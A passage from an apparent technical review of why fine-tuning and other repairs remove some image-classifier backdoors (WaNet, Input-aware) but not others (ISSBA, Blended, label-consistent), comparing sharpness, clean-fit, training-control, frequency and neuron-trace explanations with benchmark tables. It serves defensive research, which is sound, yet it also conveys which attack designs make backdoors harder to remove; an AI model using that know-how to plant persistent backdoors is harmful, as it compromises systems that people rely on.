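Coin tosses would match at least four of these six results about a third of the time. SIG may deserve less weight, because at a 10% poisoning ratio it leaves no clean airplane images in the training set, and it survived fine-tuning at 5%. There is no similar reason to discount ISSBA. The match for Input-aware is also uncertain, because most of that backdoor survived in the 2023 rerun.

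WaNet stood out on clean images as well. Most of the backdoored networks had a fairly flat loss there, but WaNet's largest eigenvalue was 176.2. This could matter more than the result on triggered images, because fine-tuning uses only clean ones. In plain gradient descent, a step with learning rate η changes the distance from the bottom of a valley from d to

(1 − η × curvature) × d

With a learning rate of 0.02 and a curvature of 5, the factor is 0.9, so the weights settle towards the minimum. With a curvature of 176.2, it is about −2.5, so the step overshoots the minimum and lands about two and a half times as far away on the other side. Fine-tuning could push a WaNet network out of its original minimum this way, which might remove the backdoor, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

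*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) argues that backdoored networks end up in sharper minima than clean ones because they have to learn two different distributions of data. Its theorem gives an upper limit on the curvature of the loss that is higher when the data include poisoned images, so the loss can be sharper but doesn't have to be. The argument also applies equally to all backdoors, so it can't explain why WaNet and ISSBA differ.

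Repairs that deliberately flatten the loss come closer to testing whether sharpness matters. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) presents a method that reached a smooth minimum on clean data for six attacks and removed their backdoors. FT-SAM, the sharpness-aware method of Zhu and colleagues, also worked on all six triggers in their rerun. However, it removed LF, which has a flat loss, about as well as the triggers with a sharp loss. Removing a backdoor doesn't require flattening the loss either. Wu and colleagues found that Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which removes BadNets and Blended, made the loss on clean images sharper in both cases.

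Comparing sharpness between networks is also difficult because curvature depends on the scale of the weights. If batch normalisation directly follows a layer, doubling the layer's weights leaves the network's output essentially unchanged but cuts the curvature for those weights to a quarter. Two networks can therefore behave identically but differ in sharpness. Wu and colleagues write that both the measurement of sharpness and its relation to performance need more study. For now, the link between a backdoor's initial sharpness and its removal is a correlation, and ISSBA is a clear counterexample.

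### Fit to clean images

Wu and colleagues prefer another explanation, that fine-tuning removes a backdoor when the network fits the clean images poorly. If the network already classifies nearly all of them correctly, fine-tuning changes it little.

Their evidence comes from two networks backdoored with the label-consistent attack, one with 5% poisoning and the other with 10%. Before repair, the first network misclassified about 25 of the 2,500 images used for fine-tuning (1%), and the second misclassified about 200 (8%). Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor far more in the second network, and also changed the neurons' average response to triggered images much more.

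The 92% is weak evidence about other attacks. Like SIG, the label-consistent attack leaves no clean airplanes in the training set at a 10% poisoning ratio. About 250 of the 2,500 fine-tuning images should be airplanes, so most of the 200 errors were probably airplanes. WaNet doesn't leave this gap in the training data.

Even so, the explanation matches the results in the reference setting well. Before repair, the three networks whose backdoors fine-tuning removed or nearly removed (Input-aware, BadNets and WaNet) had clean accuracies between 90.7% and 91.3%. The three whose backdoors mostly survived (ISSBA, LF and Blended) had clean accuracies between 92.9% and 93.5%. Fine-tuning also raised WaNet's clean accuracy from 91.3% to 93.5%, as expected if the network still had a lot to learn. However, these accuracies were measured on test images, and the explanation is about the images used for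 fine-tuning.

Across three poisoning ratios, more of the BadNets backdoor similarly survived fine-tuning when the network was more accurate on clean images. Wu and colleagues report clean accuracies of 91.3%, 92.6% and 93.1% at ratios of 10%, 5% and 1%. The share of the original attack success rate (ASR) that remained after fine-tuning was 2%, 5% and 14%. The change in poisoning ratio could be the real cause, however. At 0.5%, accuracy rose again to 93.8%, but the remaining share fell to 10%.

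WaNet's poor fit may come from the benchmark's learning-rate schedule rather than from the warp. The benchmark trains on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data, and for most attacks it gradually lowers the learning rate, which lets the weights settle. For WaNet and Input-aware, the listed schedule makes its first reduction only at pass 100, so the rate apparently stayed at its starting value throughout. Fine-tuning does lower the rate gradually, so the gains of more than two points in clean accuracy for both attacks could simply come from completing the original training.

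The 2023 rerun is consistent with this for Input-aware, which started with a higher clean accuracy and largely survived.

The benchmark takes its fine-tuning images from the training data, which is probably why a network could classify 99% of them correctly. A defender with new photographs would start with more errors. If the explanation is right, fine-tuning would then change the network more and work better than the benchmark suggests.

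So far this is a correlation too. One could test whether it is causal by saving copies of a single poisoned network at different points in training and fine-tuning each copy. The trigger and poisoning ratio would stay the same while the fit improved, but the backdoor would also become more established.

### Control over training

The attacker controls training in WaNet and Input-aware but only supplies data in ISSBA, so WaNet and ISSBA differ in more than their triggers. In BackdoorBench, for every image with the attacker's warp, a WaNet network also trains on two correctly labeled images with an altered warp. Its training schedule also differs from ISSBA's.

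In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 12 existing attacks against 17 defences to find out whether attacks that hide their triggers in images or features leave traces in the weights. Their main repair tests used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. Plain fine-tuning used 500 clean images, a fifth of what BackdoorBench provides.

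The table shows the results, in percent, of plain fine-tuning against seven of the attacks. BppAttack reduces the image's colour depth, and DFST trains the network not to rely on simple features.

| Attack | Attacker controls | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | data | 93.1 | 91.1 | 100.0 | 44.0 |
| Blended | data | 94.4 | 91.6 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
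| Label-consistent | data | 94.3 | 90.3 | 100.0 | 88.5 |
| WaNet | training | 93.6 | 91.1 | 99.4 | 1.0 |
| Input-aware | training | 92.9 | 90.8 | 97.1 | 2.2 |
| BppAttack | training | 94.2 | 91.4 | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| DFST | training | 95.2 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 2.1 |

The other five attacks continue the pattern, with no overlap in ASR between the two groups. Three data-poisoning attacks kept ASRs between 68.7% and 98.7%. The ASR fell to 0.7% for another attack with control of training, and to 10.1% for one that writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

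These results weigh against the explanation based on fit. WaNet started with slightly higher clean accuracy than BadNets and still lost its backdoor almost completely. Fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points for WaNet and 2.8 for Blended, so it seems to have disturbed both networks about equally, yet only the Blended backdoor remained. In the DFST network, the backdoor vanished while clean accuracy hardly changed. Test accuracy is an imperfect measure of how well a network fits the fine-tuning images, but these contrasts are large.

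Control of training may make a backdoor fragile because WaNet and Input-aware both use it to train the network to ignore triggers that are nearly right. The resulting backdoor responds to a narrow range of inputs, so a small change in the weights might break it. ISSBA and Blended do not train the network this way, and their backdoors respond to variants of their triggers. Fine-tuning WaNet networks trained with and without the altered warps would test this idea. Nguyen and Tran trained both kinds, but they compared them on detection and did not fine-tune them.

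The pattern has exceptions. BadNets poisons only data, but fine-tuning removes it in the reference setting. Input-aware controls training, but in BackdoorBench it survived fine-tuning at 5% poisoning, the ratio Xu and colleagues used. The attack Xu and colleagues propose also controls training, and it kept an ASR of 94.3%. Control over training alone therefore doesn't make a backdoor easy to remove, and an attacker can evidently use it to make one harder to remove.

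In one study, whether the attacker controls training correlates strongly with how easily the backdoor is removed. It also confounds every comparison of WaNet with ISSBA. An experiment could separate its effect from the trigger's by planting ISSBA's noise with WaNet's training procedure, or WaNet's warp through poisoned data alone. Until someone does this, we can't attribute the difference between the two backdoors to warping or steganography.

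### Frequencies

Another proposal concerns the kind of image detail on which the backdoor relies. In the supplement to the first edition, Wu and colleagues treat an image as a sum of waves and estimate how strongly the score for a class would respond to a slight change in each wave. They average these sensitivities over the colour channels and rescale them to run from 0 to 1:

value = (S − smallest S) / (largest S − smallest S)

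Most backdoored networks responded mainly to high frequencies, meaning abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The LF network responded more to low frequencies, as its smooth trigger would suggest. ISSBA and WaNet produced clearly different results, even though their triggered images look similar. After fine-tuning, low frequencies regained importance in the BadNets network, and Wu and colleagues say this explains why fine-tuning removes BadNets and WaNet.

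The evidence is thin. It comes from networks trained on CIFAR-100, traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, and from a randomly selected triggered image rather than an average over many. The rescaling can also mislead. Suppose the sensitivities are 0 at the least important frequency, 2 at a low frequency and 10 at a high frequency. The rescaled value at the low frequency is 0.2. If repair reduces the sensitivity at the high frequency to 2.5 and changes nothing else, the low frequency's rescaled value rises to 0.8, although the network responds to that frequency exactly as before.

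Any successful repair of a backdoor that relies on high frequencies should shift the balance towards low ones, so the shift describes the removal more than it explains it. Predictions based on frequency have had mixed success. LF relies on low frequencies, which are also abundant in natural photographs, and it mostly survives fine-tuning. But Blended, which Zeng and colleagues showed adds unusually strong high frequencies, survives even better. The frequency account remains an observation about a few images. Testing it would require varying the frequencies of one trigger, for example by smoothing it to different degrees, while keeping its ASR before repair about the same.

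### Traces in the weights

Xu and colleagues offer an explanation based on individual neurons. They measured each neuron's trigger-activated change (TAC), the average difference between its output on a clean image and on the same image with the trigger:

TAC = average over clean images x of ‖output(x) − output(x with trigger)‖

A convolutional neuron outputs a grid of numbers, and the double bars denote the length of the difference between two grids. If this length is 3 for one image and 2 for another, the neuron's TAC is the average, 2.5. A defender can't use TAC because calculating it requires the real trigger.

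Across 512 neurons in a late layer, TAC values were much higher in backdoored networks than in clean ones, and some neurons had values well above the rest. Xu and colleagues then deleted the neurons whose TAC exceeded a threshold. For each of ten attacks, they found a threshold that nearly eliminated the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high.

This tests the supposed cause by changing it. It shows that these neurons carry the backdoor and that the network can largely do without them, but it doesn't explain why some backdoors are easier to remove. Six of the 12 attacks kept an ASR of at least 44% after plain fine-tuning, so at least four of those six are among the ten. Their backdoors also depended on conspicuous neurons, but fine-tuning on clean images failed to disable them.

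The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 after each repair, in percent, and the differences are large. CLP deletes neurons that could strongly amplify small changes in their input, and it needs no data. RNP exposes backdoor neurons by making the network unlearn clean images and then recover. BTI-DBF in this comparison includes retraining with the reconstructed trigger.

| Repair | BadNets | Blended | Input-aware | WaNet |
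|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 71.7 | 100.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| ANP | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| CLP | 49.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| RNP | 13.8 | 58.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.0 | 99.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| FT-SAM | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| I-BAU | 76.0 | 8.8 | 15.7 | 0.8 |
| FST | 13.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BTI-DBF | 13.1 | 100.0 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

WaNet ended with a lower attack success rate than BadNets under all nine repairs. The Fine-Pruning row also supports an odd result from BackdoorBench, where Fine-Pruning removed WaNet's warping backdoor but left BadNets' patch trigger working on more than half of the images. A separate group has also found WaNet ranking below BadNets, with a different poisoning ratio.

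Xu and colleagues conjecture that triggers which change the image only slightly need more influential features inside the network to succeed, and that these features make the backdoor easier to find. WaNet and BppAttack fit this idea, but both also involve control of training, which could also explain why they are easier to remove. AdvDoor partly separates these explanations because its trigger is a faint perturbation and its attacker only poisons data. It kept an ASR of 68.7% after plain fine-tuning, which favours training control as the explanation. ISSBA would have been another good test, but the study doesn't include it.

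WaNet's weakness also depends on the dataset and network. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with a newer type of convolutional network, I-BAU left WaNet at 47.3% and BadNets at 26.1%, while CLP left them at 99.8% and 64.9%. FT-SAM still reduced both to about 2% or less. CLP's failure on WaNet here suggests that a faint warp doesn't always produce conspicuous neurons.

The direction in which repair moves the weights could matter as much as the distance. A separate team, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, treat normal classification and the backdoor as two tasks that the network learned one after the other. For small changes in the weights,

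change in the attacker's score ≈ gradient · change in weights

where the gradient shows how the score on a triggered image depends on each weight. Take two weights and a gradient of (0, 5). A change of (0.3, 0) has no effect on the score, however useful it is for clean images. A change of (0.3, −0.2) lowers the score by 1. Complete removal therefore requires a change that directly opposes the backdoor and leaves the clean task alone.

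Earlier research found that the clean and backdoor tasks are often nearly perpendicular, which would explain why fine-tuning on clean images can change a network without affecting its backdoor. Some overlap would help plain fine-tuning affect the backdoor by accident, but it would also make the backdoor harder to remove without losing clean accuracy. The theory doesn't predict whether WaNet or ISSBA overlaps more with the clean task. Measuring the angle between the tasks in both networks before fine-tuning would show whether it explains why one backdoor is easier to remove.

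All of these explanations concern whether the original trigger stops working, which can happen without the backdoor being erased. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) found in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* that repaired networks with an ASR near zero often keep a dormant form of the backdoor.
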